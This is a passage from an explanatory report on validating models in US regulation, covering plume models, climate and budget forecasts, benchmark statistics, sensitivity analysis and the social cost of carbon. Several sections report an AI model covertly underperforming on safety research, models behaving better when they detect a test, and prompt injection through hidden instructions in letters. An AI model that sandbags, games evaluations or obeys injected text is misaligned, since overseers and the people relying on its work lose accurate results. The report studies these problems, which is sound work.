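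The OCC suggests ranking uses by their consequences and by how much freedom the system has, not by its sophistication. A crude program that can start payments may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. This is close to FDA's reasoning, and it is hard to reconcile with a footnote that excludes a whole technology for being new. But the OCC's framework is even less binding than the guidance. The OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

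### Risks that belong to no single use

Even if every bank and agency carefully validated language models use by use, and in writing, they would miss the uses nobody declared. An employee who uses a model to summarise reports can also ask it whether a loan applicant sounds honest, and there will be no file for that use. Other uses would be too small to justify a file. SR 26-2 lets banks do little more than list and monitor models they consider immaterial, which works when there are a few dozen of them. But a general-purpose model can have thousands of minor uses, and their combined effect may be material.

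Uses can also feed into one another. The *American Banker* article points out that when several AI agents work on one process, the output of each becomes the input of the next. If each of ten steps goes right 98 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the whole chain goes right only about 82 per cent of the time (0.98¹⁰), even though each step might comfortably pass its own validation. A simple remedy is to treat the whole chain as the use and test it from end to end.

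Weaknesses that affect every use of a model are harder to deal with. Many language models will sometimes follow instructions hidden in the documents they read. Someone writing to an agency could add a line in white type telling the model to file the letter under "urgent", and a fraudster could try the same on a bank. A validation file that covers only ordinary letters will not reveal this weakness. If one agency discovers it, use-by-use validation does not oblige that agency to tell the others, who will each have to find it themselves. A change of version causes a similar problem, because it can put hundreds of validation files out of date on the same day.

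Shared models also make errors arrive together. Suppose 100 banks each ask a model whether a certain new type of payment is suspicious, and each has a 5 per cent chance of getting a wrong answer. On average five banks will be wrong. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from that average, is

√(n · p · (1 − p) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

where n is the number of banks, p the chance of error and ρ the correlation between one bank's error and another's. If the banks use unrelated models, ρ is zero and the standard deviation is about 2, so a day on which 15 banks go wrong would be very rare. If they all use the same model and it gives them all the same answer, ρ is one and the standard deviation is about 22. Nineteen times out of twenty no bank is wrong, and the other time all 100 are. A bank that validates its own use can estimate p, but it can't learn ρ without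 knowing what the other banks are using.

SR 26-2 recognises a version of this problem inside a single bank, and advises banks to assess the combined risk of models that share assumptions, data or methods. But this advice does not cover generative AI, where most of a bank's uses can depend on a single model. The OCC framework covers generative AI but disclaims "any requirement to aggregate SI risk", although Morrison Foerster lists concentrations among what a bank's internal reports may include. Only a regulator could add up the figures across banks, and neither document provides for that.

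The EU's AI Act addresses some of these risks by placing duties on the developers of general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and it requires the developer to test such a model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, however customers use it. The accompanying Code of Practice concentrates on extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A tendency to misread double negatives would probably not count as such a danger, even if every ministry in Europe used the model to sort letters from the public.

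## Comparing a model's output with reality

EPA lost *Ohio v. EPA* because it had never compared its plume model with measurements at the two power plants on Lake Erie. Courts rarely require such a comparison, but agencies make many of them anyway and have had to work out how to score a model fairly. This is difficult because a model can match the measurements by luck, or miss them through bad inputs rather than faulty equations.

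### Scoring a plume model

Suppose a model predicts the sulphur dioxide around a power station for every hour of a year, and a handful of monitors measure it. Scoring the model hour by hour can mislead. If the wind data are off by a few degrees, the predicted plume misses a monitor that the real plume hits, and the model scores very badly even if it gets the size of the peaks right. Short-term limits on sulphur dioxide apply to the highest concentrations, so a regulator cares more about the size of a peak than about its exact hour.

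EPA's *Protocol for Determining the Best Performing Model* (1992) therefore ranks the measurements and the predictions separately, and compares the top of one list with the top of the other. Its basic score is the fractional bias,

FB = 2(O − P) / (O + P)

where O is the observed value and P the predicted one. A perfect prediction scores zero. The score approaches −2 for an extreme overprediction and +2 for an extreme underprediction, and a model that predicts half of what the monitors measured scores +0.67. Because the units cancel, EPA can compare results for different pollutants.

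O and P could simply be the highest value in each list, but one freak hour can determine a maximum. EPA instead uses the robust highest concentration, which estimates the maximum from the top 26 values:

RHC = X(N) + (M − X(N)) · ln((3N − 1)/2)

Here N is normally 26, X(N) is the Nth largest value, and M is the mean of the N − 1 larger ones. The formula assumes that concentrations above X(N) become exponentially rarer as they increase, so their average excess over X(N) indicates how high the peaks are likely to be. With N = 26, the logarithm is about 3.65.

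If the 26th-highest measurement is 80 micrograms per cubic metre and the 25 above it average 120, the observed RHC is 80 + 40 × 3.65, or about 226. If the corresponding predictions are 70 and 100, the model's RHC is about 180. The fractional bias is then 2 × (226 − 180) / (226 + 180), or about 0.23. It is positive because the model underpredicts the RHC, by about a fifth.

EPA suggests first screening out models that are wrong by more than a factor of two. It admits that it has no fully objective basis for this threshold, which reflects what models achieved in earlier evaluations. This is close to what Oreskes and colleagues feared, since the models' past performance has set the standard for their future performance. The standard is also generous, because a model could pass and still predict that a factory meets the legal limit when the air nearby contains almost twice as much pollution as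 the law allows.

Models that pass the screening get a composite score. Two-thirds of it depends on how well the model predicts the 3-hour and 24-hour peaks, and the rest on how well it predicts 1-hour peaks at each monitor in six kinds of weather. Including the 1-hour peaks makes it harder to score well by getting the overall peak right in the wrong place. To find out whether one model's lead over another could be due to chance, EPA builds artificial years by drawing three-day blocks at random from the real data, and scores both models on each year. It uses blocks because today's weather resembles yesterday's, so 365 days of data contain less information than 365 independent days would.

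EPA's worked example compares MPTER, then its preferred model, with a newer model on six data sets from four Midwestern power plants. MPTER had a lower average error, 0.43 against 0.54, a difference of about twice the standard error. But the newer model was clearly better at the Muskingum River plant in 1976. At the Clifty Creek plant in 1975, the two models scored almost the same on 1-hour peaks, although MPTER predicted too little pollution and the newer model too much. An agency responsible for protecting health would be unlikely to treat those errors as equivalent, but the composite score ignores their direction, so EPA advises users to look at the component scores as well.

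EPA still uses these statistics. Its *AERMOD Model Evaluation* (2024) tested two versions of AERMOD on 15 sets of field data and found that they performed identically, as EPA had expected, because the changes between them were small. The table gives the robust highest concentrations at four of the sites, and the fractional bias calculated from them, for runs that used on-site turbulence measurements.

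| Site | Averaging time | Observed peak | AERMOD's peak | Fractional bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kincaid, Illinois | 3 hours | 618 | 615 | 0.00 |
| Lovett, New York | 24 hours | 52 | 48 | 0.08 |
| Martins Creek, Pennsylvania | 24 hours | 79 | 143 | −0.58 |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa (24-metre release) | 1 hour | 253 | 84 | 1.00 |

The Iowa result is a threefold underprediction, though it comes from only 16 hours of releases. At Martins Creek, where the monitors stood on a mountain, AERMOD predicted nearly twice the measured 24-hour peak but came within 8 per cent of the 3-hour peak. So even at a single site, the model's accuracy depends on which limit the regulator is checking.

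### Climate projections after the fact

Climate projections take decades to test, but some are now old enough. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the global temperatures that followed. It counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed warming trends included zero. Ten of the 17 were consistent. Of the rest, four projected too much warming and three too little.

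These projections combine a model of how the climate responds to greenhouse gases with an assumption about how much gas people will emit. In 1988 James Hansen, who later testified in the Vermont car case, and his colleagues published three scenarios. The one they called the most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54 per cent. But it also assumed that the forcing, the extra heat that greenhouse gases and other influences trap, would grow 27 per cent faster than it did. Most of that excess came from methane and halocarbons, a group of gases that includes refrigerants.

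To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues calculated how much each model warmed for a given amount of forcing:

implied response = F₂ₓ × ΔT / ΔF

where ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF the change in forcing from human activity, and F₂ₓ the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, about 3.7 watts per square metre. On this measure 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, including Hansen's middle scenario. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 suggests that it still ran about a fifth too hot, but that is within the uncertainty.

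The result that matters depends on the decision. Someone designing a sea wall needs to know how warm it will get, so a bad guess about emissions is as harmful to them as bad physics. A regulator who wants to know what a cut in emissions would achieve can judge the model solely on whether it gets the response to emissions right.

The correction makes some models look less accurate. Several from the early 1970s projected temperatures well because two errors offset each other. They omitted the heat that the oceans absorb, which made their response too strong, and they omitted greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak. One of them, from 1970, has a skill score of 0.91 for temperature, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change, but only 0.41 for the response to forcing. The average score for all the projections is 0.69 on both measures, so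 wider error margins may partly explain the rise from 10 consistent projections to 14. The margins are wider because nobody knows past forcing exactly.

This is still a demanding test, because modellers in 1988 could adjust a model to reproduce past temperatures but not those of 2017.

### Economic forecasts

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for the US Congress, has to assume that current laws and policies will continue. In January 2025 it projected $76 billion in customs duties for the fiscal year. The government collected $195 billion, because the incoming administration raised tariffs. CBO (2026) reports that the January projection missed the deficit by $101 billion, or by $13 billion when customs duties are excluded.

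This resembles the correction for emissions in climate projections, but it is less complete. Tariffs also affect incomes, and therefore revenue from other taxes, and CBO's adjustment doesn't remove those effects. CBO normally corrects for new laws but counts unexpected decisions by the administration as its own errors, because their effects are hard to isolate. This is sensible, because forecasters who can exclude whatever they got wrong will always look accurate. The $13 billion error is also small partly by luck. Excluding customs duties, CBO underestimated revenue by $89 billion and spending by $102 billion, and the two errors mostly cancelled out.

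Longer forecasts are less accurate. When CBO reviewed its projections from 1984 to 2023, it found this pattern for debt, which it had also tended to overestimate. CBO (2025), a review of its economic forecasts, covers only the first two and first five years of each forecast. One reason to check short horizons is that they provide more tests. Forty years contain eight separate five-year periods but only one complete 25-year period, and a single success or failure reveals little. Forecasters have also usually replaced the model by the time the 25-year result is known.

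Researchers can get more tests by using old data from many countries, as *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* did for ten economic variables and six forecasting models. Some simple models were reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years, meaning that the outcome fell within the forecast range about as often as it should. But these models extrapolate from a variable's own past, so they can't predict what a new rule would change. Checking a forecast of a rule's cost would require comparing the economy with what it would have been without the rule, which nobody can observe.

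Most work that an agency would give a language model is much easier to check than a climate projection. If the model files a letter under the wrong topic, a member of staff can notice the same afternoon. But a prediction cannot be checked until the outcome is known, so a bank that uses a model to predict which borrowers will repay thirty-year mortgages will wait about as long for a full answer as a climate modeller does.

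### What a benchmark score measures

Developers usually test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Suppose a model answers 95 per cent of 1,000 questions correctly. The standard error, which measures how far the score is likely to be off because of the luck of the draw, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) ≈ 0.007

or about 0.7 percentage points. The model's true success rate on questions of this kind therefore probably lies between 93.6 and 96.4 per cent.

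A model that makes no mistakes in 1,000 trials may still have a failure rate above zero. If the failure rate is p, the chance of 1,000 successes in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.003, so with 95 per cent confidence the test rules out failure rates above roughly 0.3 per cent. An agency that used the model on a million letters could still get up to about 3,000 wrong.

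Both calculations assume that the questions are independent, but many benchmarks contain several versions of the same question with different numbers or names. If 1,000 questions are ten versions each of 100 originals, and a model that fails one version fails all ten, the test effectively has only 100 questions and the standard error rises to 2.2 points. The same problem led EPA to draw its weather data in three-day blocks. The National Research Council warned that elementary statistical methods often don't suit environmental models, because measurements close together in space or time depend on each other. Benchmark developers often skip even the elementary methods. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Kearns, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found only 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models.

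Both calculations also apply only to cases like the ones in the test. If an agency draws its 1,000 letters from comments on a drinking-water rule, the standard error doesn't apply to letters about next year's pesticide rule, which may come from farmers instead of water companies. The agency can't calculate how different the new letters are from the old letters alone.

### Right answers and the ability behind them

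A test has construct validity if it measures the ability that people say it measures. A school arithmetic exam has little construct validity if pupils can pass by choosing the only answer that ends in a zero. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in AtmosSci-Bench, a set of 670 multiple-choice questions on atmospheric science made from 67 templates.

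They compared results on these questions in two formats. In one, the model picked from four options. In the other, it saw no options and had to write a program that calculated the answer. They corrected the multiple-choice scores for guessing with the formula (p − ¼)/(1 − ¼), and accepted calculated answers within 20 per cent of the correct one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 picked the right option 80.1 per cent of the time, or 73.5 per cent after the correction, but its programs got 53.0 per cent right. Across six models, the multiple-choice format added between 20 and 39 percentage points.

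Some of this gap came from mistakes in the benchmark. Ran and colleagues judged the answer keys of 19 templates defective, and when they removed those templates, the gap shrank to between 12 and 27 points. The models' responses show that some of the rest arose when a model calculated a wrong number, failed to find it among the options, and chose the nearest one.

Whether this makes multiple choice a bad test depends on the use. An agency that wants a model to assign each letter to one of ten topics should test it with multiple-choice questions, because the task is itself multiple choice. Such a test is less suitable for a model that will estimate pollution, because the agency won't be able to give it four options to choose from.

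Ran and colleagues also built a benchmark of 436 problems from 13 textbooks. For each problem the model writes a program, a computer runs it, and the answer counts as correct if it is within 5 per cent of the reference answer. People checked the reference answers, which come from the textbooks or, where a textbook gives none, from agreement among models from three developers. The best performer was GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched on, at 97.6 per cent, and the worst was an older open model, Qwen-2.5-72B, at 41.1 per cent. The team then used the same method to write 131 problems in four other fields, including hydrology and soil mechanics, and the five models tested ranked in the same order as on the first benchmark.

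To check whether a score of 97.6 per cent reflected mastery, the researchers changed one condition in each problem so that the usual method no longer applied. On altered versions of problems that a model had solved, the failure rate ranged from 36 per cent for the weakest of nine model configurations to 3 per cent for the strongest. The hardest alterations pushed an approximation outside its valid range, and the success rate on those was 42 per cent. In the clearest case, seven of the nine configurations returned exactly the wrong number that the researchers had predicted. EPA made the same kind of mistake in its listing of MDI, when it treated a solid as a gas.

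One of the textbook problems applied the plume equation to a "totally overcast night" and specified Turner's values for the spread of the plume. The models succeeded in 2 of 48 attempts. One model classed the air as stable, as it usually is at night, but heavy cloud keeps the ground from cooling and makes the air neutral. GPT-5.5 and other strong models did most of the calculation correctly, but they used Briggs's values in their programs and named Turner's in their answers.

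The last error should worry an agency most, because someone who read only the written answer would think the model had followed instructions. The researchers saw the error because they had the program. They also found ten responses, all from smaller models, that described a calculation that never took place. An agency that uses a language model for calculations can guard against both problems by having it write code, then keeping and checking that code.

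Ran and colleagues excluded the plume problem from their main statistics and treated it as an illustration. Their benchmark contains only textbook problems with a single right answer, which are rare in a regulator's work. Some of the reference answers could be wrong despite the human checks, because three models can agree on a wrong answer.

### Questions from the training data

A high score can also come from memory. If a benchmark's questions and answers are in a model's training data, the model may reproduce the answers without being able to solve similar problems.

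*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) looked for signs of memorisation in a benchmark of real bugs from public software projects. The researchers gave models the description of a bug but none of the code, and asked which file needed fixing. Models named the right file up to 76 per cent of the time for bugs in the benchmark, and up to 53 per cent for bugs from projects outside it. A good programmer can sometimes guess a file's name from the description, which may explain much of the 53 per cent, but the extra 23 points look more like memory.

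Ran and colleagues found no such effect in their benchmark. They changed the numbers in 346 problems, making five new versions of each, so that a memorised answer would be wrong. No model's score changed significantly. They do not claim this proves that the problems were absent from the models' training data. A model could also have learnt the method from a textbook, which would help with new numbers but not with the traps.

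Air modellers reuse test data too. The Clifty Creek measurements date from 1975, and EPA was already using them to judge models in the early 1980s, so anyone who revises AERMOD can predict some of the data it will be tested on. But AERMOD has few parameters to adjust, whereas a language model with billions of parameters can memorise a good part of a test.

One possible way around this is to test a model on data that didn't exist when its developer built it, as with the 1988 climate projections. An agency can use letters that arrived after the developer finished collecting training data, and compare the model's sorting with its own staff's. If the agency later publishes the letters and the staff's sorting, as it may have to, it will need new letters to test the next model.

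### Models that recognise a test

AERMOD gives the same result for Martins Creek whether an engineer is testing the model or deciding on a permit. A language model may respond differently in a test, because its output depends on everything in the prompt, including any signs that the prompt is a test.

Regulators have encountered this problem in products, though not in their own models. In 2015 the EPA announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and pollute less during it. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but training can produce similar behavior in a language model without anyone intending it.

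Language models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to classify each one. The score was the probability that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

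There is evidence that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI models not to secretly break rules or withhold information. For one model, o3, the rate of such behaviour in tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But after the training, the models' written reasoning mentioned more often that the situation might be a test. Altering that reasoning to state that the models were being tested made them misbehave less, and altering it to state that they weren't made them misbehave more. So the training may have worked less well than the drop suggests, and the tests can't show by how much.

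The stated purpose of a task can also affect how well a model performs it. On 4 November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. The company gave the model matched coding tasks, described in one version as safety research and in the other as research to make AI more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the first version and about 16 per cent in the second. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

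OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. The company thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, but the model didn't refuse, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed what was happening. The gap had grown during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model gets rewards for good results. OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

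For a regulator, this means that a good score under one description of a task may not hold under another. A company could test a language model on toxicology data labelled as an exercise, then use it on similar data while telling it that the results will decide whether a pesticide stays on the market. This problem doesn't arise with AERMOD, because its calculations don't depend on how the task is described.

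OpenAI's method of matched tasks is a reasonable check, but it needs a fairly large sample. With 100 tasks in each version, the standard error of the difference between 10 and 16 per cent is about 4.7 points, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. With 500 in each, the standard error is about 2.1 points, and the same gap would be unlikely to arise by chance. The check also covers only the descriptions that somebody thought to compare.

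### Questions with no right answer

All these tests need something to compare the output with, such as a measurement or an answer key. Agencies also have to answer questions that have neither. For example, when EPA weighs the cost of cleaning up a river against the benefit, it needs to know what the cleaner river is worth to people, and there is no market price to compare an estimate with.

Economists often use stated-preference surveys, in which they describe an improvement, name a tax that would pay for it, and ask people how they would vote. Since no one knows the improvement's true value, economists judge the answers by whether they make sense. For instance, people should be less willing to pay as the price rises, and more willing when they get more for the same price. Alexander and Kling (2026) applied this approach to language models in *Validity Without Ground Truth*.

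Researchers gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI a published survey about water quality in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins, and prompted each model to advise a family of four on how to vote. This makes the test stricter than it would be for a survey respondent. A respondent may have odd preferences, but an adviser is wrong to put a lower price on a policy that includes everything in another policy and adds to it.

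Nine scenarios combined three levels of improvement with three areas: the family's own watershed, one elsewhere, and the whole region. The tax was one of ten amounts, from $20 to $3,000 a year for five years, and the family's income was $35,000, $75,000 or $200,000. Alexander and Kling asked each question ten times, which came to 16,200 votes. A model's valuation of an improvement was the lowest tax at which fewer than half its votes were yes. Before the second of two rounds, they recorded what economic theory predicted about income and about the whole region, so that they couldn't adjust the predictions to fit the results.

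| What theory predicts | What the models did |
|---|---|
| Yes votes fall as the tax rises | Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the two newest, fell almost to zero at $3,000. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini barely responded |
| A policy that includes another is worth at least as much | One violation, small enough to be chance |
| A watershed without the family's home is worth less | True in all 33 comparisons |
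| The whole region is worth at least as much as the home watershed inside it | The two newest models passed every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed five times out of eight |
| Richer families should pay more | No reversals in 69 comparisons |

For a family with an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 draws of the first round, even when the tax would have taken 4 per cent of that income every year. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued the same improvement at $1,620 in the home watershed but only $919 in the entire region containing that watershed. A reader can tell that something was wrong in both cases without knowing the correct answers.

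Some of the passes mean less than they appear to. If a model still voted yes more than half the time at $3,000, its valuation had no upper limit. Two such valuations could not be compared, so Alexander and Kling left those cases out. A model that says yes to everything therefore fails the first test but can be left out of most of the later ones.

Alexander and Kling also checked whether different ways of measuring the same value agreed. In an earlier round, they had asked four of the models to name the highest tax the family should accept. Claude Haiku 4.5 typically named between $575 and $1,650, but when voting on a tax for a poorer family, it approved $3,000 every time. Alexander and Kling did not ask the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, to name a highest tax. At an income of $75,000, the values implied by Claude Sonnet 5's votes averaged about four times those of the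 people in the original survey, and GPT-5.6 Terra's about six times. Both models' values also rose faster with income than people's usually do.

Alexander and Kling say that consistent answers can still be wrong. A model could pass by applying a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance, and its training data may include economists' papers on what a good answer looks like. They withheld the name of the survey's water-quality scale to make the study harder for a model to recognise. They also listed "No" before "Yes" in every prompt, so some of the flat results could come from a tendency to choose the second option. They did not test whether the answers changed when the prompt suggested that someone would act on the model's advice. Economists already worry about this effect in people, and it is close to the problem of models that recognise a test.

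The approach should work outside economics. Suppose an agency asks a model to rate how serious each objection to a rule is. Nobody knows the correct rating, but it shouldn't fall when the writer adds good evidence, and it shouldn't depend on the writer's name. Staff can test both by editing real letters.

It is much harder to tell whether the overall level is right. The people in the water survey may have undervalued clean rivers, and in principle GPT-5.6 Terra could be closer to the truth. But an agency that used the model's figures would claim about six times the benefit the survey supports, and would have to explain the difference to the people paying for the clean-up.

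## Sensitivity and uncertainty analysis

In 1974 a court objected to EPA's assumption that power plants in New Jersey would switch from coal to oil. One remedy it offered was for EPA to show that the forecast for New York came out the same without the switch. That would have been a sensitivity analysis, in which an agency changes an input or an assumption, reruns the model and sees how much the result changes. If the result hardly changes, nobody needs to argue about the assumption. If it changes a lot, the agency knows where better data would help, and its critics know what to challenge.

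An uncertainty analysis measures the range of answers a model gives when all its uncertain inputs vary together, and a sensitivity analysis traces that range to particular inputs. An agency can do both without knowing the right answer, which makes them attractive for questions such as what a clean river is worth. But neither will reveal an error that stays the same however the inputs vary.

### One input at a time

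The obvious method is to start with the best guess for every input and change one at a time, resetting each before changing the next. This takes little computation and is easy to explain to a judge, but it can mislead badly because the effect of one input may depend on the value of another.

This happens even in the one-line plume equation. If the plume's centre is only 10 metres up, raising σz, the vertical spread of the smoke, from 20 to 60 metres cuts the concentration at ground level by about 63 per cent, because it dilutes smoke that was already there. If the centre is at 100 metres, the same change multiplies the concentration by about 22,000, because it brings down smoke that would have passed overhead. An analyst who tested only a low chimney would wrongly conclude that more vertical mixing always lowers the concentration at ground level.

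Suppose an agency tests two wordings of a prompt on two versions of a language model and counts how many letters in 100 each combination sorts correctly.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 90 | 70 |
| Wording B | 70 | 90 |

The agency starts from wording A on version 1, which scores 90, and finds that changing either the wording or the version alone lowers the score by 20 points. Changing both leaves the score at 90, rather than the 50 expected if the two effects added up, but one-at-a-time testing never tries that combination. A colleague who happened to start from wording A on version 2 would report that either change raises the score by 20 points.

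Each wording scores 80 on average across the two versions, and each version scores 80 on average across the two wordings. The averages therefore suggest that neither choice matters, even though a bad combination lowers the score by 20 letters in every 100.

### Sobol indices

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs at once, over their whole ranges. Its most common measures carry the name of the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol. For an output Y and an input X, the first-order index is

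S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

where E[Y | X] is the average output when X stays at one value and everything else varies, and Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025), which deals with models of biochemical reactions, explains the index as the reduction in variance to expect from fixing X. An index of 0.6 means that pinning down X would remove 60 per cent of the variance on average.

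The total index also counts the variation that X causes in combination with other inputs:

S_T = 1 − Var(E[Y | X₋]) / Var(Y)

Here X₋ stands for every input except X. The fraction on the right is the share of the variance that the other inputs explain on their own, so the remainder is the share that involves X.

In the table, the mean is 80 and every result lies 10 points from it, so Var(Y) is 100. The average for each wording is exactly 80, so the first-order index for wording is 0/100 = 0. Its total index is 1 − 0/100 = 1. The version has the same indices, so all the variation comes from the interaction between wording and version. The sum of the total indices also reveals this interaction. According to *Sensitivity analysis-guided model reduction of a mathematical model of pembrolizumab therapy* (2025), a study of a cancer treatment, total indices add up to exactly 1 only if the inputs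 don't interact, and here they add up to 2.

The drawback is the amount of computing. According to the same study, calculating an index for every combination of n inputs takes 2ⁿ integrals, which is about a million for 20 inputs. Most analysts therefore estimate only the first-order and total indices, from random samples. For 20 inputs, a standard scheme with 1,000 starting samples takes about 22,000 model runs. That many runs is easily practical for the plume equation but not for a climate model that takes weeks to run.

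The method also needs a probability for every value of every input, because the variance can't be calculated without one. The figures above treat the two wordings as equally likely. If the agency will use wording A nine times out of ten, version 1 averages 88 and version 2 averages 72, and the first-order index for the version rises from zero to 0.64, even though the model hasn't changed. Having to assign probabilities is a small problem for wind speeds, which have a long record, but a much bigger one for inputs that nobody has counted.

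Many modellers still change one input at a time. Andrea Saltelli, who helped to develop the global methods, reviewed highly cited papers with colleagues in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (2019), and they found that 42 per cent failed to explore the range of inputs properly. Saltelli and Paola Annoni had earlier explained the problem geometrically. If the possible inputs form a cube with the best guess at its centre, one-at-a-time testing moves only along lines through the centre parallel to its edges, so it never leaves the ball that just touches the cube's faces. With two inputs, the ball is a circle that covers 79 per cent of a square. With three it fills 52 per cent of the cube, and with ten, about 0.25 per cent. The word "false" in the 2019 title is a little too strong, because a poor method still gives the right answer when the inputs barely interact, but the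 modeller can't know whether that is the case without trying some combinations.

### The social cost of carbon

The best-known dispute over a sensitive assumption in US regulation concerns the social cost of carbon, the estimated harm in dollars from each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted. Refrigerator makers challenged it in *Zero Zone*. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) calculates it in four steps. The first projects population, income and emissions to 2300. A climate model then converts emissions into temperatures, a damage function converts temperatures into monetary losses, and discounting converts future losses into present value. EPA uses thousands of random draws to carry the uncertainty in each step through to the next.

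A discount rate is the percentage by which a loss counts for less with each year that it lies in the future. EPA reported its results for three of them, in 2020 dollars per metric ton:

| Discount rate in the near term | Emitted in 2020 | Emitted in 2030 | Emitted in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 120 | 140 | 200 |
| 2.0% | 190 | 230 | 310 |
| 1.5% | 340 | 380 | 480 |

At a constant discount rate of 2.5 per cent, $100 of damage a century from now is worth about $8 today, compared with $14 at 2 per cent and $23 at 1.5 per cent. (EPA's rates vary over time, so its calculation is more complicated.) Suppose a rule would have cost $150 for each tonne of emissions it prevented in 2020. Its cost would exceed its benefits at 2.5 per cent but fall below them at 2 per cent, with no change in the evidence about the climate.

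By comparison, the damage function matters surprisingly little. EPA used three, built in quite different ways, and with the discount rate fixed, the choice between them changes the 2020 figure by less than a fifth. EPA sensibly averaged the results of the three functions but kept the results for the three discount rates separate. To average over the rates, or to calculate a Sobol index for them, EPA would have needed the probability that 2 per cent is the correct rate, and it isn't clear what such a probability would mean. EPA took its rates from observed market interest rates, which are evidence of how people weigh their own present against their own future. Whether the same weights should apply between people alive now and people born in 2150 is a value judgement.

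Earlier official estimates depended on a second value judgement, about whose losses to count. In 2017 the first Trump administration told agencies to reconsider the estimates. According to EPA, the agency kept the existing models but tried to count only damage inside the United States, and used discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent. Global ELR's *EPA releases updated elevated estimates for the social cost of greenhouse gases* (2024) gives the resulting range as $1 to $7 a tonne. In 2021 the Biden administration went back to worldwide damage and a central rate of 3 per cent, and got $51 for 2020. With the same models and the same 3 per cent rate, counting worldwide rather than domestic damage raised the figure about sevenfold. Using a 7 per cent rate instead cut the domestic figure from about $7 to about $1. The domestic figure was also technically weak because the models left out many of the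 ways damage abroad affects Americans.

Current US policy is to avoid using such a figure. An executive order of January 2025 disbanded the group of agencies that maintained the common estimates and withdrew its work. Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025) that the occasions for putting a dollar value on greenhouse gases would be "few to none". Under the memo, agencies should do the least analysis their statutes require and normally consider only domestic effects. Even where a court requires them to estimate emissions in tonnes, they should not convert the estimate into dollars. Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, reported that the memo revoked the $190 figure. The White House still listed the memo in July 2026. The figure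 may soon have few uses anyway. Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation* describes EPA's recent repeals as groundwork for abandoning climate regulation, if the courts allow it.

Clark's memo gives uncertainty as the reason and lists eight sources of it, including economic growth, technology, the discount rate and whether human emissions are changing the climate at all. It argues that setting such doubtful dollar figures beside more concrete costs misleads the public. The concern has some merit, because an agency that can pick any number between $1 and $340 can justify almost any rule, or having no rule. But a cost-benefit calculation with no figure for climate damage treats the damage as zero, which is below every value in EPA's table. In 2008 a federal appeals court sent back a fuel-economy rule because the value of cutting emissions was "certainly not zero".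 The usual response to a wide range is to report it and to say whether the rule would still be worthwhile at each end.

### Auditing the question

Even a thorough global analysis covers only the inputs that a model has. EPA's model omits most of the effects of changing rainfall and extreme weather, and the possibility that warming sets off an abrupt change such as the collapse of an ice sheet. It therefore treats each of these as causing zero damage. Random sampling can't reveal these omissions, because the model has no inputs for them.

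Saltelli and colleagues proposed a broader check, called sensitivity auditing, in *What do I make of your latinorum?* (2013). An auditor examines a model's framing as well as its numbers, including who chose the question, which assumptions were left unstated, and who benefits from them. One rule is to check that the model addresses the right question before checking its calculations. Another is to check whether modellers have exaggerated or played down the uncertainty to suit a conclusion. This second rule applies both to an advocate who quotes $190 as if it were a measurement and to an official who treats a wide range as a reason to count nothing.

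Auditing doesn't produce a score, and competent auditors may disagree about which question was right. It also has no natural end, since someone can always suggest another framing. Still, agencies already face a rough version of it in notice and comment, where anyone can object that the agency has modelled the wrong thing.

### The inputs of a language model

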